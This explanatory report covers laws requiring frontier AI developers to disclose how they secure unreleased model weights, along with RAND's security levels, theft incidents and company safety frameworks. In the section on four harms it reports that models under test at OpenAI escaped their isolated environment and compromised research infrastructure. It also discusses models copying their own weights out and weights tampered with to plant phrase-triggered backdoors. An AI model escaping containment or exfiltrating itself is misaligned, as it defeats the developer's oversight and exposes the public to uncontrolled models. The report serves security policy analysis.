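# Mandated disclosure of how frontier AI developers secure their model weights

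## Model weights, theft and the laws that address it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to any input. The company stores them in very large files, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a description of how they secure weights they have not released, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security. The European Union requires adequate protection but lets each developer name the attackers it is defending against. Several companies had written policies on securing weights before any of these laws passed.

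### What weights are, and why a stolen copy stays stolen

A language model turns its input into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next fragment of text. The weights start out more or less random, and training on an enormous body of text gradually adjusts them until the predictions are good. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

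RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting weights, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies (RAND 2024). It singled out weights from the other secrets an AI company holds largely for economic reasons. Weights condense everything that went into making them, including the computing power, the data and the engineers' improvements to the training method. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model is cheap by comparison. RAND estimated that it cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so a thief with GPT-4's weights and a budget equal to its training cost could have generated more than 15 trillion tokens. Apart from computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, meaning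 the plan of its layers and how they connect. Many engineers have to know that plan and one of them could memorise it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

Ordinary users never have access to a model's weights. They send requests over the internet to the developer's servers, which run the model and return its replies. This lets the developer control how people use the model by filtering requests, keeping logs, looking for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. The developer loses these controls when a thief runs a stolen copy on other machines. The copy keeps any tendency to refuse requests that the developer trained into it, but that tendency is also stored in the weights, so someone who holds them can train it out.

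A developer cannot undo the theft of its model weights. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. If it does, the police can seize a hard drive, but they cannot show that it held the only copy. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a model it serves from its own machines can correct it for every user at once, but the correction does not reach the stolen copy.

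A stolen model loses commercial value as newer models surpass it, but its danger declines less. A model that can give real help to someone building a biological weapon can still give that help three years later, whatever newer models can do by then.

RAND saw some reasons for optimism about protecting weights. Weights run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer easier to spot or block than the theft of a document. Most people who work with the weights also don't need to read them in full, so a company can place them behind an interface that permits use and resists copying. RAND judged weights hard to secure, but easier than the architecture or the training data. Once a developer has released weights for download, there is no point in guarding any particular copy, so the state laws cover only unreleased weights.

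### Four harms

"Weight security" covers at least four separate problems, and a defence that works against one may do nothing against another.

Theft by outsiders is the familiar threat to model weights. These outsiders range from amateurs with borrowed tools to the intelligence services of major powers, a gap in capability so wide that RAND built its five security levels around it.

Insiders are harder to stop than outsiders because a strong perimeter is no obstacle to an employee or contractor with legitimate credentials. Developers can reduce this risk by letting fewer people read the weights, requiring a second person's approval, and recording what everyone does.

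Unlike theft, tampering doesn't require moving the weights out of the developer's systems. An attacker could alter them in place, perhaps to plant a behaviour triggered only by a particular phrase, and the developer would then ship the altered model to its customers. Monitoring for large outbound transfers would not detect this. RAND limited its report to theft, copying and mimicry, treating model integrity as important but out of scope, so a high grade on its scale does not indicate protection against tampering. California's legislature covered unauthorised modification as well as transfer.

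The last harm is a model copying its own weights out of the developer's control. The attacker in this case is software that the developer is running, often with permission to execute code on the developer's machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models being tested at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. According to the paper, the company then moved to tighten access to model weights. A model would need that kind of access to copy itself out, but the incident was not a case of a model doing so.

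### What the public record contains

As of December 2026, no one is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights through a break-in or espionage, but weights have leaked. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

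A developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen, because copying them leaves the originals in place. If it does find out, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. The law does little to overcome that reluctance. In California, the theft of weights counts as a reportable incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury.

There is better evidence about thefts of other things from AI companies, and about people reaching models they had no right to use.

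The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to trial evidence summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Meanwhile, he was discussing a post as chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founding another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. They described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer for training and running large models.

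In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. In August the trial judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the trade-secret counts. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

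Ding's case shows that an employee of one of the world's best-resourced technology companies could move its AI secrets to a personal account over most of a year and still be working there months later. It does not show that an insider could have taken the weights. Ding took none, and the two thousand pages he did take are tiny compared with terabytes of weights. RAND was counting on the size of the weights to make them harder to steal.

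In the spring of 2026, malicious code that attackers had inserted into TanStack, a widely used open-source library, infected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the attackers accessed a limited set of internal source code repositories and stole some credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised its intellectual property, and it hired an outside forensics firm to help investigate. The repositories also held the certificates that computers use to recognise genuine OpenAI apps, so the company began replacing them.

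OpenAI had already chosen the security settings that would have blocked the malicious download and was rolling them out in stages, but the two devices had not received them yet. Under a law that requires developers to describe their security, the company could have accurately stated that it was adopting these controls while both devices remained vulnerable.

The third case involves a model itself. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Within weeks the press reported that a small group had been using it. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said the group got in because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up. According to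 The Next Web, Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that vendor or affected Anthropic's core systems.

By these accounts, the group used Mythos but did not copy it. That is a much smaller loss, because the developer can revoke the group's access, which it could not do if the group had a copy. Still, the group gained access through a contractor and a vendor, and a developer's description of its own practices may reveal little about how its vendors behave.

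These losses are often confused with distillation, in which someone sends a model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. In September 2026 three US agencies (the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency) warned that six firms based in China were using distillation to extract the abilities of American models on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces an imitation and leaves the original weights where they were, so tighter security around them would not have stopped it.

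### Three kinds of rule

Anthropic published a voluntary framework, its "responsible scaling policy", in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a "preparedness framework" that December, and other developers have since published their own. These documents set out the safeguards, including security measures, that a company promises to have in place for models with particular capabilities. Each company decides how demanding its framework is and can rewrite it at any time, and no regulator enforces it.

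The state laws require a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that covers, among many other topics, its cybersecurity practices for unreleased weights. The legislature chooses the topics, but the developer decides which practices to adopt and describe. A developer that guards its most dangerous model with little more than passwords meets the duty to describe its security if its published framework openly says so. It would break the law if the framework promised guarded server rooms and it then used passwords instead.

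A duty to protect requires security to meet some standard, such as "reasonable" or "adequate", so a developer that is candid about its security still breaks the law if that security falls short. The EU's AI Act imposes this kind of duty. These terms are vague, and much depends on who decides what is adequate and against which attackers.

Voluntary security policies and legal duties to describe them overlap in practice. The legal duty grew out of the voluntary policies. The California Legislature found that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Because a developer must comply with the framework it publishes, any voluntary promise it includes becomes enforceable, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise less. The legislature said it intended to create more transparency, but also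 that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care. The main dispute about laws of this type is whether disclosure leads developers to take more care.

### Who must comply, and from when

The state laws apply the framework duty only to a "large frontier developer". The developer must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. California counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same thresholds, and its law applies to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

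The law's revenue and computing thresholds do not measure danger. A start-up that has raised billions but sold almost nothing could hold weights as valuable as anyone's and not have to publish a framework, although as a frontier developer it would still have to report critical safety incidents. A developer that reached the same abilities using less computation than the threshold would fall outside the law. California's legislature recorded in its findings that smaller developers, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation.

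Of the three state laws only California's is in force at the end of 2026. The main dates are these:

- **May 2024:** RAND publishes its report on securing model weights, with five levels of security.
- **July 2025:** The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which lists security measures that developers can adopt to meet their duties under the AI Act.
- **September 2025:** California's governor signs SB 53, which takes effect in January 2026.
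- **January 2027:** New York's RAISE Act takes effect. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed the final, amended version in March 2026.
- **January 2027:** Illinois's SB 315 takes effect, with its framework and audit duties following from 2028.

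## How security levels grade protection by attacker

A security level is a claim about which attackers would probably fail to steal a model's weights. RAND introduced five levels, SL1 to SL5, in its 2024 report. It defines SL3, for example, as a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders. RAND also published a list of suggested controls for each level, which it calls a benchmark, but these controls do not define the level. Two developers can reach the same level with different controls. A developer can also have every control on the SL3 list and still fall short of SL3 because a flaw the list does not cover makes it an easy target for a criminal gang. Publishing a developer's controls therefore does not by itself show which attackers they would stop.

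### Five classes of attacker

RAND matched each security level to a class of attack, which it calls an operational capacity (OC1 to OC5). It defines each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and by what the attackers have before they start. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions in full. The table summarizes them.

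| Class of attack | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access | SL3 |
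| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

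The OC levels classify operations, so one organisation can appear in more than one of them. A major intelligence service usually operates at OC4, but at OC5 when the target is among its top priorities. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 ones. Whether SL4 protects a developer from such a state therefore depends on how highly the state prioritises stealing the weights.

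The budgets cover only what the attackers spend on the operation itself. States build tools once and use them many times, so a $10 million operation may depend on far larger earlier spending.

RAND grouped insiders and criminal syndicates together in OC3 because defending against one costs about as much as defending against the other, although the measures only partly overlap. The SL3 benchmark includes both sets of measures, so a developer that could protect its weights from every criminal syndicate but not from its own research staff would not be at SL3. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

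RAND's wording also weakens towards the top of the scale. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard state operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. A developer can therefore meet the definition of SL4 and still be likely to lose its weights if it is attacked often enough. If its defences stop 95% of OC4 operations and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

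### How RAND built the scale

RAND began by listing 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, undermining the access controls, bypassing them, attacks specific to AI, special access to data or networks, physical entry, compromise of suppliers, and human intelligence such as bribery. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world use. Without such evidence, it included a vector if several experts attested to secret cases or a majority thought the technique was new but likely.

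Experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. RAND collected the scores over several rounds and held workshops where the experts could argue with each other. It describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion because many experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. RAND discarded any claim of infeasibility that known cases contradicted.

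RAND used the scores to place most controls, assigning the defence against a given vector to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1. For example, if the experts gave a technique a 1 for the first three attacker classes and a 3 for OC4, the defence against it first appears in the SL4 benchmark. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably out of reach for everyone below OC4, so a company that plans only for criminals can ignore them. RAND then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add backup defences in case others fail.

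The experts mostly agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details at SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter for protection against states. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### What each level adds

Each benchmark includes everything in the ones below it. SL1 is roughly what a company gets from modern cloud services, multifactor login and regular software updates. SL2 is good industry practice applied everywhere. The table shows the main additions above SL2.

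| | SL2 | SL3 adds | SL4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted weights, on servers only, in guarded data centres | Central storage on dedicated machines | Isolated storage with fewer means of communication |
| Access | Hardware security keys | An interface that resists copying; approval by more than one person | Specialised hardware for all external interfaces; encryption of weights in use |
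| Monitoring | Logs of sensitive actions; tracking of copies | Automated detection of unusual activity | Logs protected in hardware; hardware limits on output |
| Staff | Regular security training | An insider-threat programme | Occasional tests of employees' integrity |
| Testing | Outside reviews | An elite outside team with access to the design and code | Repeated automated and manual attempts to take the weights |
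| Independent layers of security | None specified | Two | Four |

At SL3 a developer has to assume that the attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through a software flaw unknown to the vendor. The developer should therefore let fewer people and programs access the weights, and have a second defence behind the first. SL3 also includes sweeps of the premises for hidden devices, decoys that expose intruders, and suppliers whose security is as good as the developer's own. RAND's experts disagreed on how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

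At SL4 the developer can no longer trust software at the critical points, because a state may know of many undisclosed flaws in it. The most important guarantees have to come from hardware. One example is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps data in memory encrypted even while processing them. SL4 also changes how the company runs. The developer vets its investors, and its security team can refuse to compromise when other parts of the business object.

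### A worked example

Larkfield, an invented developer, has weights that take up two terabytes. It has everything on the SL2 list and nearly everything on the SL3 list. It keeps the weights on dedicated servers, requires a colleague to approve each session with them, watches for unusual activity, runs an insider-threat programme and pays an elite outside team to attack it. It has also adopted one SL4 control, allowing only approved programs to run on those servers. But it has no interface that resists copying. Its researchers study the inside of the model, and an approved session lets them read the whole weight file.

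That one gap keeps Larkfield at SL2. A disgruntled researcher can get a session approved for real work, copy the file with a permitted program and move it out in pieces. Monitoring might catch this, but nothing prevents it, and the SL4 control does not stop someone who uses only approved software. RAND warns that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

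If Larkfield builds the interface, so that researchers submit experiments and get back results but never the weights file, it meets the SL3 benchmark. It still falls short of SL4, because a state agency with an unknown flaw in the interface's software could take control of the interface and copy the weights out. Copying two terabytes over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection takes about 27 minutes. A hardware limit of one megabyte per second stretches that to 23 days, even if the attacker controls all the software, which gives Larkfield a chance to notice.

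RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting output. Some thought it was an extremely useful defence that did little harm to legitimate work, while others thought it was ineffective and very harmful to that work.

### Whether anyone can measure a level

A security level is a prediction about attacks that mostly have not happened. RAND calls it "challenging and even controversial" to judge which real systems meet the requirements. The absence of a known breach is weak evidence of security, since the developer may never have been a target or may have missed the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

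Hiring attackers is the closest thing to measuring a developer's security level. If they reach the weights, the developer has not met the level being tested, but their failure doesn't prove that it has, because they may have been unlucky or not skilled enough. Such a test is practical for SL3, because any company with $500 million in revenue can afford ten professionals working for several months on a budget of $1 million. Testing for SL4 is much harder, because a commercial testing firm has no legal protection for intercepting communications and no stock of state hacking tools. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the lead author of the 2024 report, proposed that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. Even those attacks would fall well short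 of an OC5 operation, which may take a thousand people several years.

RAND did not intend developers to replace such a test by showing that they have every control on the benchmark list. It says the lists are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A developer that consistently falls short of the SL3 list has reason to doubt that it is at SL3, but one that satisfies the list may still fall below SL3 if, for example, it has a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

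Following RAND's SL5 list could create weaknesses. The list would restrict a developer to software it wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that new internal tools have far fewer users than popular public ones, so their flaws are more likely to go unnoticed. The essay acknowledges that the list may include more than is necessary, or not enough.

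RAND still had good reason to publish lists, because general cybersecurity frameworks let each organisation set its own requirements, and organisations that use them can end up with very different ideas of what robust security is. That is tolerable when a company risks only its own money, but the public shares the risk from frontier models, and the lists at least give outsiders something to compare a company's security with. The EU's Code of Practice also combines a statement about attackers with a list of measures.

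### How a level changes when the developer does nothing

RAND's definitions fix the attackers' numbers, time and budget, but what ten people can do with a million dollars changes over time. If AI makes attackers better at breaking in, a developer at SL3 can fall to SL2 even if its defences stay the same. RAND scored the vectors as of 2024 and said some scores might change substantially.

There are signs that this is happening. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how AI companies protect their internal models, the time between the discovery of a software vulnerability and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. The essay suggests that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may now rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. If so, an amateur with a thousand dollars and access to such a model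 could be much more dangerous than the amateur RAND's experts had in mind.

Defenders have the same tools, and *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that AI will help a great deal with finding and fixing flaws. Nevo thinks attackers will benefit sooner, because they can use a new tool immediately, while defenders have to evaluate it, get approval and install it across critical systems. It is unclear which side will gain more in the long run. Either way, a claim to be at SL3 is informative only if it has a recent date.

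RAND's five classes of attacker all consist of people, so they leave out the AI model itself. Lisa Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that developers should treat their own models as a new type of insider threat. A model that tries to copy itself out has no budget or staff, but it may have better access than any employee.

### How far away SL5 is

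RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe that anyone could use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its SL5 benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security and for weights to be stored with no connection to the outside world, except where the model is serving users. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist. RAND gave no date, but said some of the work might take years and a developer would probably need help from the national security agencies.

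Estimates made after RAND's report are a little more specific. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* put the necessary research and development at perhaps five years. Nevo wrote that the United States was years away and that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and protect them from top-priority state attacks. Nevo expected full-scale SL5 sites to cost tens of billions of dollars and wanted the government to start with small pilot sites that would run finished models but not train new ones.

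The most detailed plan so far is from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that Thiergart co-leads and that includes security engineers from the frontier developers. In March 2026 it completed the first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5 within six months of deciding it needs that level. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is written as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and leaves for later versions most of the other controls that SL5 would need.

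The design has two nested zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the internet, inside buildings that follow US government rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence. People and AI models can do research there. Within it are "weight enclaves", the only places where programs can use the weights directly. Every program must pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run in an enclave. A physical limit on bandwidth restricts how much data can leave an enclave, even if all other defences fail. Anyone who wants to move more data has to carry it out on encrypted drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

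That design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such internal use to become the main source of a frontier model's value as AI automates AI development. The design is much less useful to a company that wants to sell access to the same model over the internet. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open problem whether a developer could keep serving a model to users at all under SL5.

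The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and whether any encrypted long-distance link could withstand attack by a state. Thiergart and colleagues find current AI chips inadequate. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a separate processor for some of their protection, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attack. According to MATS, an AI safety research programme, the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

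### Levels for things other than stolen weights

Tampering, which RAND's 2024 levels leave out, may be harder to prevent than theft. *Implications of the AI security gap* explains that a developer can tightly limit outgoing data, because the results of experiments are small, but not incoming data, because training needs enormous quantities of outside material. An attacker can hide something harmful in that material.

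The 2026 draft standard does cover tampering. It would have developers quarantine and screen all outside data before using it, but it describes the best available screening as insufficient against sophisticated attackers. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, develop separate voluntary levels for protection against tampering, including two meant to protect against the same state attackers as SL4 and SL5.

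RAND extended the scale in July 2026 to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that improve models or make them cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. They drew on 20 experts and listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new. A thief with enough computing power can use an important insight in every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one working model.

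Insights are also harder to protect. Someone can give one away in a short conversation, so limits on bandwidth do little. The experts rated several kinds of leak as feasible even for amateurs. The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people have all of it. At ISL4, the company also restricts employees' foreign travel, remote work and use of social media. A company may reasonably choose ISL2 for its insights and the equivalent of SL4 for its weights, so a statement that a company "is at SL3" is incomplete unless it names the asset.

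Both RAND reports describe what it would probably take to keep a given asset from a given attacker. They don't specify how much protection a particular model needs, and they leave it to others to decide which attackers to defend against. Several developers have done so in their voluntary frameworks.

### Estimates of where developers stand

No independent body has published an assessment of any frontier developer's security level. The only estimates come from people who know the field, who do not present their evidence in enough detail for anyone else to check it.

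Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, and some were much lower. Thiergart added that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops. A developer that allows this does not meet even the SL2 benchmark, which confines weights to servers.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, which discusses events up to the spring of 2026, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. By definition, that would leave their weights exposed to the ordinary operations of a capable state. The essay also lists lapses at Anthropic that look like failures of basic practice. Besides the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview through a contractor, a misconfigured publishing system revealed the model's existence early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code. These incidents make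 the SL3 estimate harder to take on trust, but they do not refute it, because none involved a theft of weights, which may be much better protected than a publishing system.

The same essay found two relevant controls in a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. One lets only approved programs run and is on the SL4 list. The other limits how much data can leave, but Anthropic enforces this limit in the network, while the SL4 benchmark calls for a hardware limit. As with Larkfield, having some of the SL4 controls does not put Anthropic at SL4.

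## Security levels in companies' own safety frameworks

Several developers have promised to secure a model's weights to a specified, stricter standard if tests show, or cannot rule out, that the model has a certain dangerous capability. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of the policy's third version, Anthropic calls these "if-then" commitments.

Strict security is expensive, and it slows research by limiting researchers' access to the weights. A conditional promise lets a developer put off the expense and the slowdown until it has a model worth protecting. It also commits the developer before anyone knows how inconvenient the promise will be.

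The hard case is a model that becomes dangerous before its security is ready. Suppose a company has promised SL3 for any model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Tests suggest its newest model could do so, but the security team needs another six months to reach SL3. The company can stop work on the model, delay the release while using it in-house, carry on and publish its reasons, or change the promise. Delaying the release limits misuse by customers but does little to prevent theft, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist.

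### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's policy has had nine versions. It originally sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's. From 2024, each level had one standard for securing weights and another for preventing misuse by customers. The ASL-3 security standard applied once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction, or could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In the May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

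Anthropic defined ASL-3 by the attackers it was meant to protect against, as RAND does with its own levels. The standard covered criminal gangs, corporate spies, hacktivists and state programmes that targeted many organisations, but not states that targeted Anthropic specifically.

Anthropic's running log of changes to the policy lists the controls the company was planning for ASL-3 in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic described these plans as non-binding. Staff would get only temporary access to the weights, and would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a hardware key. Researchers would have tools that work without direct access to the weights. The company would also plant fake weights as bait and sweep its offices for listening devices. Much of this is also on RAND's SL3 list.

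Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It applied the standard as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, although it had not confirmed this.

Eight days earlier, a new version of the policy had narrowed the standard. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

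Anthropic gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July 2026. The weapons danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it saw the main danger as a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require anyone to steal it.

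The first argument is incomplete because an employee who posted the weights online would also put the model in many people's hands, where no patch could fix it. The point about numbers is stronger, since a small group of trusted staff may well include no thief. But RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so after the change a developer could fully meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

The timing also counts against the change. A conditional promise is valuable largely because it is made early, and Anthropic narrowed this one just before it was due. This does not prove Anthropic would have failed the older standard.

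### What Anthropic's 2026 rewrite did to the higher levels

Before 2026, Anthropic made security promises about models more capable than the ones it had. Its 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security, which was supposed to stop theft by states, for any model that could dramatically speed up AI research. But Anthropic had defined only the lower levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in detail. In March 2025 it had also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level by the time its models reached the level below, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups.

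In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and split it into two parts. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the second sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against states is now among the recommendations in the second part, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The current version has three thresholds that bear on theft:

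- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** If a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make them, Anthropic "will maintain" or improve its ASL-3 protections. Its recommendation to the industry is weaker on theft, asking for precautions against "opportunistic" thieves.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** This threshold applies to a model that could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the industry.
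- **Automated research.** If a model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at up to five times their cost, or AI doubled the pace of AI progress, Anthropic again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry. Its own plan is to fund "moonshot" research projects on security and to log and analyse all critical development work.

At the last threshold, the industry would also need to guard against insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. So Anthropic considers sophisticated insiders a serious threat, but asks for protection against them only at a much higher capability level than ASL-3.

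A fourth threshold concerns models that might sabotage the organisations using them. It carries no recommendation on weight security.

Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for the protections it already has, but its current policy no longer lists the attackers those protections should stop. Anthropic says it will keep them at least as strong as before, but an outsider cannot tell from the policy who could get past them.

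Anthropic gives two reasons for the rewrite. First, listing controls for future models proved too rigid, so it now prefers to specify the argument a developer should be able to make about risk. Second, if a careful developer pauses while its competitors continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

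The weakness of the competition argument is that every developer can make it. A company that drops a binding promise because its rivals might not keep theirs gives those rivals the same excuse. Anthropic also says its earlier policy acted as a "forcing function" that got difficult safety work done. It wants its new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals, to have the same effect, but describes these goals as "not hard commitments". One of the first goals was to launch the moonshot projects, a research step that does not itself secure any weights. By April 2026 Anthropic had made progress by launching them and replacing that goal with more detailed ones.

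Anthropic no longer has a general duty to stop if its security falls behind. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that describes its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk and explains why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the case is good enough. If the case depends heavily on other developers posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Anthropic says it may pause in any circumstances and would strongly consider it, but it promises to pause in only two situations, both of which depend on its rivals.

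The triggers have also changed. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that it would not consider the automation threshold crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace steady. The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but a model that speeds up research that much could still be very valuable to a thief.

### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

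Google DeepMind began recommending a security level for each dangerous capability in February 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, uses RAND's level numbers only to refer to the goals of each level and leaves the choice of controls open.

| Capability | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the people who would gain most are unlikely to be skilled thieves |
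| Substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2+ | States might want the model, but defences can adapt after a theft |
| Systematic manipulation of beliefs and behaviour | 2+ | Harm would be slower, and society can defend itself |
| Substantial acceleration of AI progress | 3 | A thief could build more powerful models, though the weights alone would be only part of what is needed |
| Full automation of any Google team working on AI capabilities | 4 | A thief could quickly reach capabilities far beyond the others here |

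Google DeepMind created level 2+, which is not one of RAND's levels, by extending RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. These include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and tests that imitate advanced hacking groups. Level 2+ is therefore aimed at much the same people as SL3, but Google DeepMind does not claim it would probably stop them.

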